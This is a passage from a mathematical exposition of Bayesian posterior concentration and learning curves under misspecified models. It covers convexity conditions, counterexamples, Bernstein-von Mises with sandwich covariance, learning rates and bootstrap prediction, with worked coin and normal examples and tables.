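The last condition implies the second, and the second implies the first. If A is convex, the three are equivalent, by a minimax theorem that lets one swap the order of choosing p and α. Without convexity, the power a member needs may shrink towards zero across the set, so that no single power works for every member.

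The equivalence is useful because the first condition is the easiest to check and the last is the one the proof needs. Suppose A is convex and satisfies all three. Give a second learner a prior that covers only A. As with any Bayesian learner, the marginal likelihood is the product of its one-step predictions, so the average of R over A equals the product of the ratios

(second learner's prediction for x_i) / p*(x_i).

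Each prediction is a mixture of members of A and therefore lies in A. Whatever the earlier data were, the α-th power of the next ratio has expected value at most e^(−δ), so after n observations the α-th power of the product has expected value at most e^(−nδ). The numerator of the posterior therefore shrinks exponentially, except on a set of samples whose probability also shrinks exponentially. The denominator shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so the posterior probability of A goes to zero with probability one.

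For the restricted learner, let A contain the coins from 0.75 to 0.9. Here α = 1 works. For one toss, the expected value of p/p* is 0.976 at θ = 0.75 and smaller for the rest of A, so after 1,000 tosses the expected value of the average ratio over A is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. This bound is loose, since in a typical sample the 0.75 coin has a ratio of about e^(−31.5), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Its ratio is that small because its divergence exceeds the floor by 0.0315 nats per toss.

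The set of all members farther than ε from p* is rarely convex, since it surrounds p*. The remaining step is to cover it with convex pieces that each lose their posterior mass. If finitely many pieces are enough, the result follows. Otherwise, the proof needs a bound on either the number of pieces, which the entropy condition provides, or their prior probabilities.

### Convex families and parametric families

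In a convex family, any mixture of two members is also a member. The coins between 0.7 and 0.9 are an example, and so is the set of all mixtures of a given collection of densities. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that in such a family

expected value under q of p/p* ≤ 1 for every member p.

The argument uses a mixture that puts a small weight λ on p and the rest on p*. The mixture is in the family, so its expected log loss cannot be lower than that of p*. At λ = 0, the derivative of this loss with respect to λ is 1 minus the expected value of p/p*. The derivative cannot be negative, because then a small enough λ would make the loss lower than that of p*.

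The inequality holds for the restricted learner, where p = 0.8 and p* = 0.7 give an expected value of 0.952. The two-coin family of 0.5 and 0.8 is not convex, and its expected value of 1.12 violates the inequality. Mixing the 0.8 coin into the 0.5 coin lowers the loss, and a mixture with weights of two thirds on 0.5 and one third on 0.8 gives the true coin.

The inequality removes most of the obstacles described so far. It makes the expected value of p/p* finite. The power α = ½ works again, with a Hellinger distance that gives each outcome x the weight q(x)/p*(x). The closest density, if one exists, is unique wherever q is positive. Kleijn and van der Vaart apply this to mixtures of normal densities whose centres lie in a bounded interval. Their prior on the weights is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over probability distributions. If q/p* is bounded, the posterior concentrates on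 the closest mixture at the rate (ln n)/√n, even though the family has infinitely many parameters.

Most parametric families are not convex. A mixture of two normal densities with different means is not normal, so one cannot place it in the family and compare it with p*. One could enlarge the family to include all mixtures of its members, but the closest density in the enlarged family might then be a different one. Sriram and Ramamoorthi (2014), in *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response*, use continuity in place of convexity. They take a bad member p₁ and write the ratio for a neighbouring member p as

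p/p* = (p₁/p*) × (p/p₁).

A small power of p₁/p* has expected value below 1, because p₁ is worse than p*. If the expected value of p/p₁ varies continuously with θ, it stays close to 1 for every p near p₁, so a small power of the product p/p* also has expected value below 1. For coins with p₁ = 0.8, the expected value of p/p₁ at the neighbour 0.79 is only 1.0125. A small neighbourhood of p₁ therefore loses its posterior mass whether or not it is convex. If the parameter set is compact (closed and bounded, in the finite-dimensional case), finitely many such neighbourhoods cover all parameters outside a given distance from θ*, which completes the proof.

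They also assume that the expected value of ln(p/p*) is continuous in θ, that the prior puts mass near θ*, and that a small divergence gap implies a small distance in θ. Many textbook families on a bounded parameter range meet these conditions.

Sriram and Ramamoorthi apply the result to estimating a quantile, such as the median, by fitting asymmetric Laplace densities that all have the wrong shape. The posterior still concentrates on the true quantile if the density of the data is continuous and positive there. If the range of θ is unbounded, they also require the data to have a finite mean.

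### When prior mass near the closest member is not enough

A well-known condition in the well-specified theory is that, for every η > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of members whose divergence is within η of the minimum. In the misspecified case, this condition alone does not guarantee concentration on p*. Ramamoorthi and colleagues give two counterexamples in an appendix.

Let q be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the closest density p* be uniform from 0 to 2, so that the floor is ln 2. The prior puts all its weight on a sequence of densities f_k, each with height b_k between 0 and 1 and height 2(1 − b_k) between 1 and 1.5, where b_k rises towards ½. The divergence of f_k is −ln b_k, which falls towards ln 2, so the prior has mass arbitrarily close to the floor. But p* has a quarter of its probability above 1.5, where every f_k has none, so the total absolute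 difference between f_k and p* never falls below ¼. All the data lie between 0 and 1, so they carry no information about how a density spreads its probability above 1.

The other counterexample does give prior mass to neighbourhoods of p*, and concentration still fails. Again p* is uniform from 0 to 2, but q lies between 0 and 1 and rises very steeply near 1. Half of the prior goes to densities g_a that have height ½ only up to a point a below 1, so any observation above a rules out g_a. Because q is so concentrated near 1, the largest of n observations is close enough to 1 that the surviving g_a have prior mass less than e^(−n). The other half of the prior goes to densities f_k, for integers k ≥ 3, with weights that fall as 2^(−k). Each f_k has height ½ − 1/k between 0 and 1 and puts its remaining probability on the point k. When k is large, f_k fits the data almost as well as p* does. The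 posterior therefore moves to the f_k, which stay far from p* because they put more than half their probability on a point that never occurs.

This example is extreme because the entropy of q is minus infinity, so the floor is infinite and only the members' log losses differ by finite amounts. In both examples the learner's forecasts are bad only where q is zero. In the second, the most heavily weighted f_k after 1,000 observations has k near 55, and its log loss is only about 0.04 nats above the plateau of ln 2. Judged by log loss, the posterior has done nearly as well as if it had found p*. Ramamoorthi and colleagues therefore favour a distance that weights each outcome by q(x)/p*(x), which ignores regions where q is zero. If the family is compact in that distance, prior mass close to the floor is enough for the posterior to concentrate.

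A prior can also put too much mass in remote parts of a large family. De Blasi and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, control this with a condition on the prior instead of a count of covering sets. They cover the family with small Hellinger balls B₁, B₂, … and require the sum of prior(B_j)^α to be finite. This holds automatically if finitely many balls cover the family; otherwise the prior mass of the balls must shrink quickly. Weights proportional to 2^(−j) satisfy the condition for every α, but weights proportional to 1/j² do so only for α above ½.

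In the well-specified case, the condition needs to hold for only one value of α. In the misspecified case, De Blasi and Walker require it for every α below ½, with balls that shrink as α does. They measure each member by (1 − expected value of (p/q)^α)/α, which approaches D(q || p) as α goes to zero but can rank members wrongly at larger α. For q = 0.6, the 0.72 coin has a divergence of 0.033, above the fair coin's 0.020. At α = ½ its value is only 0.016, below the fair coin's divergence, so ruling it out requires a smaller α.

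They conclude that the posterior concentrates in Hellinger distance on the whole set of closest densities, however many there are. They also argue that a statistician who does not know whether the family contains q should choose a prior that meets the stronger requirement. In several of their examples, doing so has no drawback. One example uses densities whose logarithm is an infinite sum of cosines with independent normal coefficients, where coefficient j has a standard deviation proportional to j^(−1−r) for some r > 0. This prior meets both versions of the condition.

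If the aim is only to predict well on average, the prior-mass condition suffices without any limit on the size of the family. Martin and Hong (2018), in *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions*, prove this for well-specified families and extend their analysis to misspecified ones. The argument uses the marginal likelihood. Restricting the integral over θ to the members within ε of the floor can only make it smaller, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It follows that

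average excess loss over the first n predictions ≤ ε + (1/n) ln(1/m),

where m is the prior probability of the members within ε of the floor. For the restricted learner with a uniform prior, taking ε = 0.001 gives m ≈ 0.0104, so the average excess over the first 1,000 predictions is at most 0.0056 nats. The bound concerns only the average, and only from above. The Bayes prediction may do better than p*, and the posterior may lie somewhere other than θ*, while the bound still holds.

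### Data that are not identical or not independent

All the results so far assume independent draws from one density. In regression with chosen inputs, each outcome has its own density, which depends on the input x. Sriram and Ramamoorthi prove concentration in this setting for functions θ(x) in a compact set. The long-run fraction of inputs near any given point in their range must be positive. If every input equals 5, for example, the data leave the slope of a line undetermined. They also assume that one function in the family gives the smallest divergence at every x simultaneously. A family of straight lines meets this requirement if the true median is linear in x, but generally does not if the true median is curved. The best line overall then fits some inputs worse than another line would, and their theorem does not apply.

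For data that depend on the past, the natural replacement for the divergence is the divergence rate, the long-run expected log-likelihood gap per observation. Suppose each toss of a coin repeats the previous result with probability 0.9. A forecaster who knew this rule would have an expected log loss of 0.325 nats per toss. Now suppose the learner's family contains only independent coins, with θ the probability of heads. Half the tosses are heads in the long run, so the log-likelihood per toss is highest at θ = 0.5, and the posterior concentrates there. The learner's loss is then 0.693 nats per toss, so the floor on its excess loss is the difference, 0.368 nats.

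In 2009 Cosma Shalizi proved a general theorem of this kind for misspecified families with infinitely many parameters and data with complicated dependence. The theorem mainly assumes that each member's average log-likelihood ratio converges to its divergence rate, and that the prior gives exponentially small probability to members for which this convergence is slow. The posterior then concentrates where the divergence rate is smallest, and the probability of a set bounded away from that minimum falls exponentially. Sriram and Ramamoorthi describe the results as general but the conditions as somewhat stringent.

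### Every sequence of outcomes, and data that depend on the learner

One can also drop the assumption about how the data arise. For outcomes with finitely many possible values, the log-likelihood of a sequence under a member p equals

−n × [D(f || p) + entropy of f],

where f is the list of observed frequencies. The posterior odds between two members therefore depend on the data only through f and n. In the two-candidate example, 60 heads in 100 tosses give odds of 4,700 to 1 whether the coin was fair, biased or controlled by someone else.

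Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, turn this identity into a bound that holds for every sequence on which Bayes' rule is defined. The bound concerns all the members whose divergence from f exceeds the smallest attainable value by more than ε. After n observations, their total posterior probability is at most a constant times e^(−αεn), for any α below 1. The constant depends on ε, α and the prior, but not on the data. The bound requires the prior to give every ball of a given radius centered in its support at least some minimum positive probability. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a similar result in 1990 for priors that cover all possible distributions, which excludes misspecification. Fudenberg and colleagues also use the bound to obtain a rate for Berk's theorem, and extend it to learners who model their data as a Markov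 process, in which each outcome depends on the previous one.

The bound covers members that fit the observed frequencies nearly as well as the best one, but these need not lie near it. Suppose the candidates are coins with head probabilities ¼ and ¾, with equal prior weight, and the outcomes alternate, starting with a head. After any odd number of tosses there is one more head than tails, so ¾ is the unique closest member to the observed frequencies. The posterior odds in its favour are 3 to 1 at each of these points, because the difference in divergence between the two coins shrinks as 1/n, which cancels the growth in the number of observations n.

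A bound that holds for every sequence is most useful when the learner's own choices affect the data. Suppose a learner can toss either of two coins, with head probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, but its model family assumes that both coins have the same head probability θ. Its payoffs make the first coin the better choice when θ is above 0.45 and the second when θ is below 0.45. The closest member is θ = 0.6 if it keeps tossing the first coin and θ = 0.3 if it keeps tossing the second, and either belief leads it to keep tossing the same coin. The outcomes of early tosses can determine which coin it settles on. In both cases the posterior concentrates on the closest member, but which member is closest depends on which coin the learner keeps tossing.

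In 2016 Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo extended Berk's result to settings where the learner's actions influence the data. In their Berk–Nash equilibrium, each action is optimal given a belief, and the belief is concentrated on the members closest to the data that those actions generate. In the two-coin example, always tossing the first coin with belief 0.6 and always tossing the second with belief 0.3 are both equilibria. The process may never settle. Fudenberg and colleagues credit Yaw Nyarko with pointing out in 1991 that a misspecified learner whose actions influence the data may cycle. There may then be no single θ* and no fixed floor for the learning curve to approach.

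## How fast predictions approach the floor

Once the posterior concentrates on θ*, the learning curve approaches the plateau L*. If the closest member of the family is unique and lies away from the edge of the parameter range, the excess loss usually shrinks in proportion to 1/n, with a constant that depends on the kind of prediction. When normal densities with variance 1 and unknown mean are fitted to data with variance 3, the excess is 1.5/n for the plug-in prediction, 2/n for the Gibbs prediction and about 0.5/n for the Bayes prediction. If the data had variance 1, as the family assumes, the excess would be 0.5/n for the plug-in prediction and 1/n for the Gibbs prediction, but still about 0.5/n for the Bayes prediction.

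### The score matrix and the Hessian

The gradient of log p(x|θ) at θ* is a list of d numbers called the score of the observation x. It shows how much a small change in each parameter would raise the log-probability of x. The scores average to zero under q, because θ* minimises the expected log loss, but single observations pull the parameters in different directions. The score matrix I measures the size of these pulls:

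I = expected value, under q, of score × scoreᵀ,

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The Hessian J is the matrix of second derivatives of D(q || p(x|θ)) at θ*. It determines how fast the expected log loss L(θ) of a member rises as θ moves away from θ*:

L(θ) ≈ L* + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ J (θ − θ*).

With one parameter, I and J are single numbers. For normals with variance 1, the score is x − θ*, so I is the variance of the data and J is always 1. If the data have variance 3, then I = 3.

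In *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, Watanabe relates the two matrices by J = I − Q. Here Q is the expected value, under q, of the second-derivative matrix of p(x|θ) at θ* divided by p(x|θ*). If q is p(x|θ*), the two densities cancel and Q is the integral of the second derivatives of p(x|θ) at θ*. That integral is zero because every density in the family integrates to one, so I = J. But I = J does not imply that q is in the family. For Laplace data with variance 1 and the same normal family, I and J both equal 1, although the floor is 0.072 nats.

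### A normal posterior of the wrong width

The two matrices determine the shape of the posterior and the scatter of its centre. Write θ = θ* + h/√n, and let G be the sum of the n scores divided by √n. For large n the log-likelihood ratio between θ and θ* is approximately

hᵀG − ½ hᵀJh.

This is a quadratic in h that peaks at h = J⁻¹G, so the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is close to θ* + J⁻¹G/√n. The exponential of the quadratic is proportional to a normal density with covariance J⁻¹. The prior density hardly changes over a region of width 1/√n, so it approximately cancels when the posterior is normalized. The posterior is therefore approximately normal with mean θ̂ and covariance J⁻¹/n.

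The estimate θ̂ varies from sample to sample because G does. By the central limit theorem, G is approximately normal with mean zero and covariance I, so θ̂ scatters around θ* with covariance J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n. Statisticians call J⁻¹IJ⁻¹ the sandwich covariance. If I = J, it reduces to J⁻¹, and the width of the posterior matches the scatter of its centre.

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem makes the normal approximation precise, and *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) extends it to families that do not contain q. Under the paper's conditions, the largest difference between the probabilities that the posterior and the normal distribution assign to the same set tends to zero. The closest member's parameter θ* must lie in the interior of the parameter set, J must be invertible, and the prior density must be continuous and positive near θ*. The log density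 must also vary smoothly with θ, and the posterior must concentrate on θ* at the 1/√n rate already described for smooth families.

The theorem describes a limit, and with more parameters, its normal approximation needs more observations to be accurate. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews versions with explicit error bounds, in which the approximation is accurate when d³/n is small, for d parameters and n observations. With 10 parameters, the bound would be useful only with many more than 1,000 observations.

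### Credible intervals that miss too often

A 95 per cent credible interval contains 95 per cent of the posterior. In a well-specified family it also contains the true parameter in about 95 per cent of large samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart's example shows how this property fails. With variance-1 normals and a flat prior (a constant density over the whole line), the posterior is normal around the sample mean x̄ with variance 1/n. The 95 per cent interval is therefore x̄ ± 1.96/√n. If the data have variance 3, x̄ has standard deviation √3/√n, so the interval covers θ* with probability

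P(|Z| < 1.96/√3) = P(|Z| < 1.13) ≈ 0.74,

where Z is a standard normal variable. More data do not help, because the interval and the scatter of its centre shrink at the same rate. With data of variance 100 the coverage is about 16 per cent, and with variance 1/3 it is 99.9 per cent. Kleijn and van der Vaart conclude that coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

Credible intervals can have the right coverage for some parameters but not for others. Suppose the family contains all normal densities and the data have a Laplace density. Both I and J are then diagonal. Their entries for the mean are equal, so a credible interval for the mean has the right coverage. For the variance, the entry in I is 2.5 times the entry in J, because the heavy tails of the Laplace density make the sample variance fluctuate more than it would for normal data. The 95 per cent interval for the variance therefore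 covers the true variance in only about 78 per cent of large samples.

The mismatch also occurs when the observations are not identically distributed. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) derives the same limit for models in which each group of observations has its own hidden variables. The width of the posterior does not harm point estimates. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that the posterior mean and median have the same limiting distribution as θ̂, and Bochkina notes that the sandwich covariance is the smallest variance an unbiased estimator of θ* can have when q is unknown. The width does matter for decisions that rely on it. Bochkina reports a theorem by Müller that decisions based on an artificial normal posterior, centred at θ̂ with the sandwich covariance, have a lower expected loss in large samples than decisions based on the original posterior.

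### The excess loss of each prediction

The quadratic formula for L(θ) turns these covariances into learning curves. If a vector v has mean zero and covariance C, the expected value of vᵀJv is tr(JC), where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

The plug-in prediction uses θ̂, whose covariance around θ* is J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n. Its expected excess loss is therefore

½ tr(J × J⁻¹IJ⁻¹)/n = tr(IJ⁻¹)/(2n).

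The Gibbs prediction draws θ from the posterior. The drawn value differs from θ* by the error of θ̂ plus an independent error with covariance J⁻¹/n. The additional error contributes ½ tr(J × J⁻¹)/n = d/(2n), and the total is

(d + tr(IJ⁻¹))/(2n).

The Bayes prediction averages the densities before taking the logarithm, and this lowers the loss. When the posterior is narrow,

log of the average of p(x|θ) ≈ average of log p(x|θ) + ½ × posterior variance of log p(x|θ).

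The Bayes loss is therefore the Gibbs loss minus half the expected posterior variance of log p(x|θ). Near θ*, a small change in θ changes log p(x|θ) by the score times that change, so the posterior variance is scoreᵀJ⁻¹score/n. Its expected value under q is tr(IJ⁻¹)/n. Subtracting half of this from the Gibbs excess gives

(d + tr(IJ⁻¹))/(2n) − tr(IJ⁻¹)/(2n) = d/(2n).

The excess loss over the plateau has the same leading term as in a well-specified family because the two misspecification terms cancel. Noisier scores make θ̂ vary more around θ*, which raises the loss of every member the learner draws. They also make the members differ more in their predictions for each new observation, which increases the benefit of averaging by exactly the same amount. The prior affects only smaller terms, provided its density is smooth and positive at θ*.

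Amari and Murata (1993) proved in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion* that the plug-in loss exceeds its limit by m*/(2n), where m* measures the model's complexity and equals the number of parameters if the model contains the truth. They obtained similar relations for Bayes and Gibbs learning. In *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari give the plug-in loss as L(θ*) + tr(IJ⁻¹)/(2n) in the notation used here, without assuming that the network can represent the truth. Fushiki's *Bootstrap prediction and Bayesian prediction under misspecified models* (2005) credits the formula for the Bayes excess under misspecification to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

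The Bayes prediction beats the plug-in prediction when tr(IJ⁻¹) is larger than d. For free-variance normals (d = 2) and Laplace data, tr(IJ⁻¹) = 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, and the excesses are 1.75/n for the plug-in prediction and 1/n for the Bayes prediction. For uniform data, the variance term drops from 2.5 to 0.4 because a sample variance fluctuates less when the data have no tails. The trace is then 1.4, and the plug-in excess is 0.7/n, lower than the Bayes excess of 1/n.

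Murata and colleagues add a term for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters against the loss gradient of one randomly chosen training example. If the step size ε stays constant, the parameters keep fluctuating around θ̂, which raises the expected loss by about ε tr(I)/4. More data do not reduce this extra loss. In the normal example with ε = 0.01, it is 0.0075 nats, equal to the plug-in excess at n = 200. At larger n, most of the excess comes from the step size.

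### The same answer from the marginal likelihood

The cancellation looks like a coincidence in the derivation above. The marginal likelihood gives another route to d/(2n) that explains it. Write F(n) for minus the log marginal likelihood, as before. Replacing the likelihood by its normal approximation around θ̂ and integrating over θ gives

F(n) ≈ total training loss of θ̂ + (d/2) ln n + a constant.

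The middle term arises because the likelihood is large only in a region of volume proportional to n^(−d/2). The maximum-likelihood fit adapts to its own sample, so its expected training loss is lower than nL*, by tr(IJ⁻¹)/2. That reduction does not grow with n. Hence

E[F(n)] ≈ nL* + (d/2) ln n + a constant,

and the misspecification term sits inside the constant. The learning curve is the one-step increase of E[F(n)], which removes the constant and leaves L* + (d/2) ln(1 + 1/n), or about L* + d/(2n). The argument also requires that the neglected terms change by less than order 1/n from one step to the next.

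Lv and Liu (2010), in *Model selection principles in misspecified models*, study this expansion for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. They point out that the remainder is bounded in the classical well-specified analysis but not obviously bounded when the family is wrong, and they rederive the expansion from the theory of θ̂ under misspecification. They choose prior model probabilities that favour models with small divergence, and the resulting selection criterion adds a penalty for misspecification to the usual penalty for the number of parameters. The misspecification penalty can change which family scores highest at moderate n, but a bounded term does not affect the learning curve to order 1/n.

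### An exact check

For variance-1 normals and a flat prior one can compute every excess without approximation. Let the data have mean μ and variance v. The plug-in prediction is normal with mean x̄ and variance 1, and its expected excess is half the expected value of (x̄ − μ)², which is v/(2n). The Gibbs prediction adds 1/(2n) for the random draw. The Bayes prediction is normal with mean x̄ and variance 1 + 1/n, and its expected log loss is

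½ ln(2π) + ½ ln(1 + 1/n) + (v + v/n) / (2(1 + 1/n)).

The numerator of the last term is v(1 + 1/n), so the term equals v/2 for every n. The plateau is ½ ln(2π) + v/2, and the Bayes excess is exactly

½ ln(1 + 1/n),

whatever the value of v. The data need not be normal, since the calculation uses only their mean and variance.

| Observations, n | Plug-in excess (v = 3) | Gibbs excess (v = 3) | Bayes excess (any v) | d/(2n) |
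|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.347 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.0477 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.00498 | 0.005 |

After the first few observations, the floor is much larger than any of these figures. If the data are normal with variance 3, the floor is 0.451 nats, which at n = 100 is 30 times the plug-in excess and about 90 times the Bayes excess.

The Bayes excesses over the next M predictions after n observations sum to ½ ln((n + M)/n). *Information criteria for multistep ahead predictions* obtains the corresponding total for well-specified families, (d/2) ln((n + M)/n), by adding the one-step terms. From n = 100 to n = 200, the Bayes excess totals 0.347 nats for one parameter. A plug-in learner that keeps the fit from the first 100 observations has a total excess of 0.5 nats over the same stretch if v = 1, and 1.5 nats if v = 3. With v = 3, the floor adds 45.1 nats to each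 learner's total.

These are averages over samples, and a single learning curve can look different. For large n the Bayes excess in one sample is about

[1 − v + n(x̄ − μ)²] / (2n).

With v = 3 this is negative whenever n(x̄ − μ)² is below 2, which happens in about 59 per cent of samples. The Bayes prediction has a variance slightly above 1, which is closer to the true variance of 3, so it beats the closest member when x̄ is near μ. The other samples, where x̄ is farther from μ, bring the average up to +0.5/n. For the plug-in prediction the excess is never negative in any sample. Murata and colleagues' variance formula gives it a standard deviation of 2.1/n in this example, larger than its mean of 1.5/n.

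### When the closest member lies on the edge

The learner whose prior covers only head probabilities from 0.7 to 0.9 does not meet the conditions. Its expected log loss rises linearly from θ* = 0.7, so J plays no role. Its posterior width is of order 1/n, so the marginal likelihood shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Therefore E[F(n)] ≈ nL* + ln n + a constant, and the Bayes excess is about 1/n, twice the usual d/(2n) for one parameter.

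At n = 1,000 the Bayes excess is therefore about 0.001 nats. The plug-in prediction does far better. Its expected excess shrinks exponentially with n, because the prediction equals 0.7 unless more than 70 per cent of the tosses are heads.

### Estimating the loss from the training data

A learner who does not know q cannot compute the expected loss but can estimate it using the same 1/n terms. The average training loss of θ̂ is below L* by tr(IJ⁻¹)/(2n), and its expected loss on new data is above L* by the same amount. The gap between them is tr(IJ⁻¹)/n, which the Takeuchi information criterion estimates by estimating I and J.

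For Bayes predictions, Watanabe replaces the matrices with a quantity called the functional variance, V. It is the posterior variance of log p(x|θ) at each training observation, summed over the sample. At η = 1 the theorem states that

expected Bayes loss ≈ expected Bayes training loss + E[V]/n.

In the example with variance 3 and n = 100, the Bayes training loss averages L* − 0.025 and V averages about 3. Adding V/n to the training loss therefore gives L* + 0.005 on average, the correct height of the learning curve. Watanabe calls this estimate of the Bayes loss, multiplied by n, the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), and proves that V and the estimated tr(IJ⁻¹) differ only by terms of order 1/n in regular families. The equation holds on average, but in a particular sample the difference between the Bayes loss and the Bayes training loss fluctuates by an amount of the same order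 as the correction.

### Other learning rates

The Bayes result depends on the posterior having covariance J⁻¹/n. Suppose that a learner averages members drawn around θ̂ with some other covariance S/n. The steps that gave the Bayes excess now give

[tr(IJ⁻¹) + tr(JS) − tr(IS)] / (2n).

The second term is the loss added by using members other than θ̂, and the third is the loss removed by averaging them. The whole expression equals the plug-in excess when S = 0 and d/(2n) when S = J⁻¹.

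A learning rate of η changes the posterior covariance to J⁻¹/(ηn), while the centre stays near θ̂. Substituting S = J⁻¹/η gives Watanabe's formula for the excess of the Bayes prediction:

[(d − tr(IJ⁻¹))/(2η) + tr(IJ⁻¹)/2] / n.

In the example with variance 3, the excess loss over the plateau is (1.5 − 1/η)/n to order 1/n. Standard Bayes (η = 1) gives 0.5/n, and very large η approaches the plug-in value of 1.5/n. The 1/n term is zero at η = 2/3. At η = 0.5 it is −0.5/n, so the loss is below the plateau, and an exact calculation gives an excess of −0.034 at n = 10 and −0.0048 at n = 100. Smaller η helps here because it widens the posterior and therefore the prediction, and the variance-1 normals are too narrow for the data.

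With data of variance 1/3, the formula becomes [1/(3η) + 1/6]/n. The excess falls as η grows, so the plug-in prediction is best. In general, a smaller η lowers the excess if tr(IJ⁻¹) is greater than d and raises it if tr(IJ⁻¹) is less than d, so misspecification alone is not a reason to lower the learning rate.

The formula assumes that ηn is large, so it does not imply unlimited gains as η approaches zero. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) shows that a learning rate that shrinks with n reduces the effective sample size from n to nη. With η = 1/√n, the posterior contracts towards θ* no faster than about n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, η is 0.01 and the posterior is as wide as the standard Bayes posterior after 100 observations.

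In the normal example, such a wide posterior can improve predictions. With n = 100 and data variance 3, the best learning rate for prediction is about 0.005, so the 100 observations together count as half of one. The Bayes prediction is then a normal with variance 3.03, and its loss is only 0.005 nats above the entropy of q. Averaging normals over their mean happens to produce a wider normal that fits q well, but the posterior hardly locates θ*. The choice of η therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict or to estimate θ*.

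The effect of a fixed η on the forecast disappears in large samples. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites the result that, for bounded η, the prediction converges to the plug-in prediction as n grows, and notes that predictive performance is then insensitive to η. This is consistent with the formula, whose terms all shrink as 1/n.

### Averaging over bootstrap fits

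In one dimension, the learning rate η = J/I, which is 1/3 in the example, gives the posterior a variance equal to the sandwich variance of θ̂. The 95 per cent interval then covers θ* in 95 per cent of samples, and the excess is −1.5/n. With several parameters, a single learning rate cannot do this. When a normal family with free variance is fitted to Laplace data, matching the sandwich variance requires η = 1 for the mean and η = 0.4 for the variance.

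The bootstrap adjusts the spread in every parameter direction at once. It draws n observations with replacement from the data, fits the family by maximum likelihood, and repeats this many times. The bootstrap prediction is the average of the fitted densities, an application of the machine-learning method called bagging. The resamples come from the observed data, whose distribution is close to q, so the fits scatter around θ̂ with approximately the sandwich covariance. The posterior's width comes from the assumed family instead, and Fushiki attributes the difference between the two predictions to this. *Variational bagging* (2025) proposes bagging to correct the coverage of credible sets.

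Putting S = J⁻¹IJ⁻¹ into the general expression gives the excess of the bootstrap prediction. Subtracting it from the Bayes excess of d/(2n) gives Fushiki's theorem:

Bayes excess − bootstrap excess ≈ (1/(2n)) × sum over i of (λ_i − 1)²,

where the λ_i are the d eigenvalues of IJ⁻¹. (These λ_i are unrelated to the learning coefficient.) The sum is never negative, and it is zero only if I = J. When I and J differ, the bootstrap prediction therefore has the lower expected loss in large samples. Fushiki assumes that θ* is unique and that I and J are positive definite.

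Fushiki works out three one-parameter examples. In the normal example, the gain is (σ²/τ² − 1)²/(2n), where σ² is the variance of the data and τ² is the variance of every density in the family. The second example fits gamma densities with a fixed shape r, for which IJ⁻¹ is r times the variance of the data divided by the square of their mean. The third fits the line y = ax, with normal noise of known variance, when the true curve is a power of x. The table applies the formulas to the settings Fushiki simulated. In the regression rows, the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise variance is 0.01.

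| Family and data | IJ⁻¹ | Plug-in excess × n | Bayes excess × n | Bootstrap excess × n | Floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1; normal data, s.d. 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.318 |
| Normal, variance 1; normal data, s.d. 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 0.5 | −0.28 | 0.220 |
| Gamma, shape 2; lognormal data, log s.d. 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.489 |
| Gamma, shape 2; lognormal data, log s.d. 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.138 |
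| Straight line; true curve x^0.5 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0.5 | −0.48 | 1.000 |
| Straight line; true curve x^1.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.255 |

The bootstrap has a lower excess than Bayes in every row, as the theorem implies. The theorem does not imply that the bootstrap beats the plug-in prediction, and in the three rows where IJ⁻¹ is below 1, the plug-in prediction has a lower excess than both. Averaging widens the forecast in these examples, and in those three rows the family is already too wide for the data.

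Fushiki checked the theory by simulation, using 1,000 bootstrap samples per prediction and, in the normal and gamma experiments, averaging the loss over 10,000 simulated data sets. The Bayesian learner used a uniform prior on the normal mean and the regression slope, and a prior proportional to 1/θ on the gamma rate θ. In the normal example, the bootstrap prediction did better than the Bayes prediction, as the theory predicts.

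These gains are small compared with the floors. For the straight line fitted to x^0.5, the bootstrap saves about 0.98/n nats relative to Bayes. At n = 100 that is 0.01 nats, while the floor is 1 nat. Replacing the line with a curve could save a hundred times as much. Fushiki similarly argues that users will look for a better family when misspecification is severe, so the comparison matters mainly when misspecification is moderate. Fushiki expects the bootstrap to have a larger advantage in high-dimensional models but reports no tests on real problems. Fushiki also notes that a strongly informative prior can make the Bayes prediction differ greatly from the plug-in prediction, and that Bayes then sometimes does very well. The 1/n comparison assumes a prior that is weak relative to the data.

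## How the curvature of the family changes the approach

The excess losses of the plug-in and Gibbs predictions depend on how the score matrix I compares with the Hessian J. In most of the examples so far, I and J differed because the data had more or less noise than the members of the family. They can also differ when the noise level is correct, if the members form a curve and q lies to one side of it. In the extreme case J falls to zero, and the excess shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

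### Straight and curved families

Suppose the typical error of a measuring instrument is a fixed percentage of the quantity it measures. If the true value is u, the readings are normal with mean u and standard deviation au, where a is known. These densities form a one-parameter family within the two-parameter family of all normal densities.

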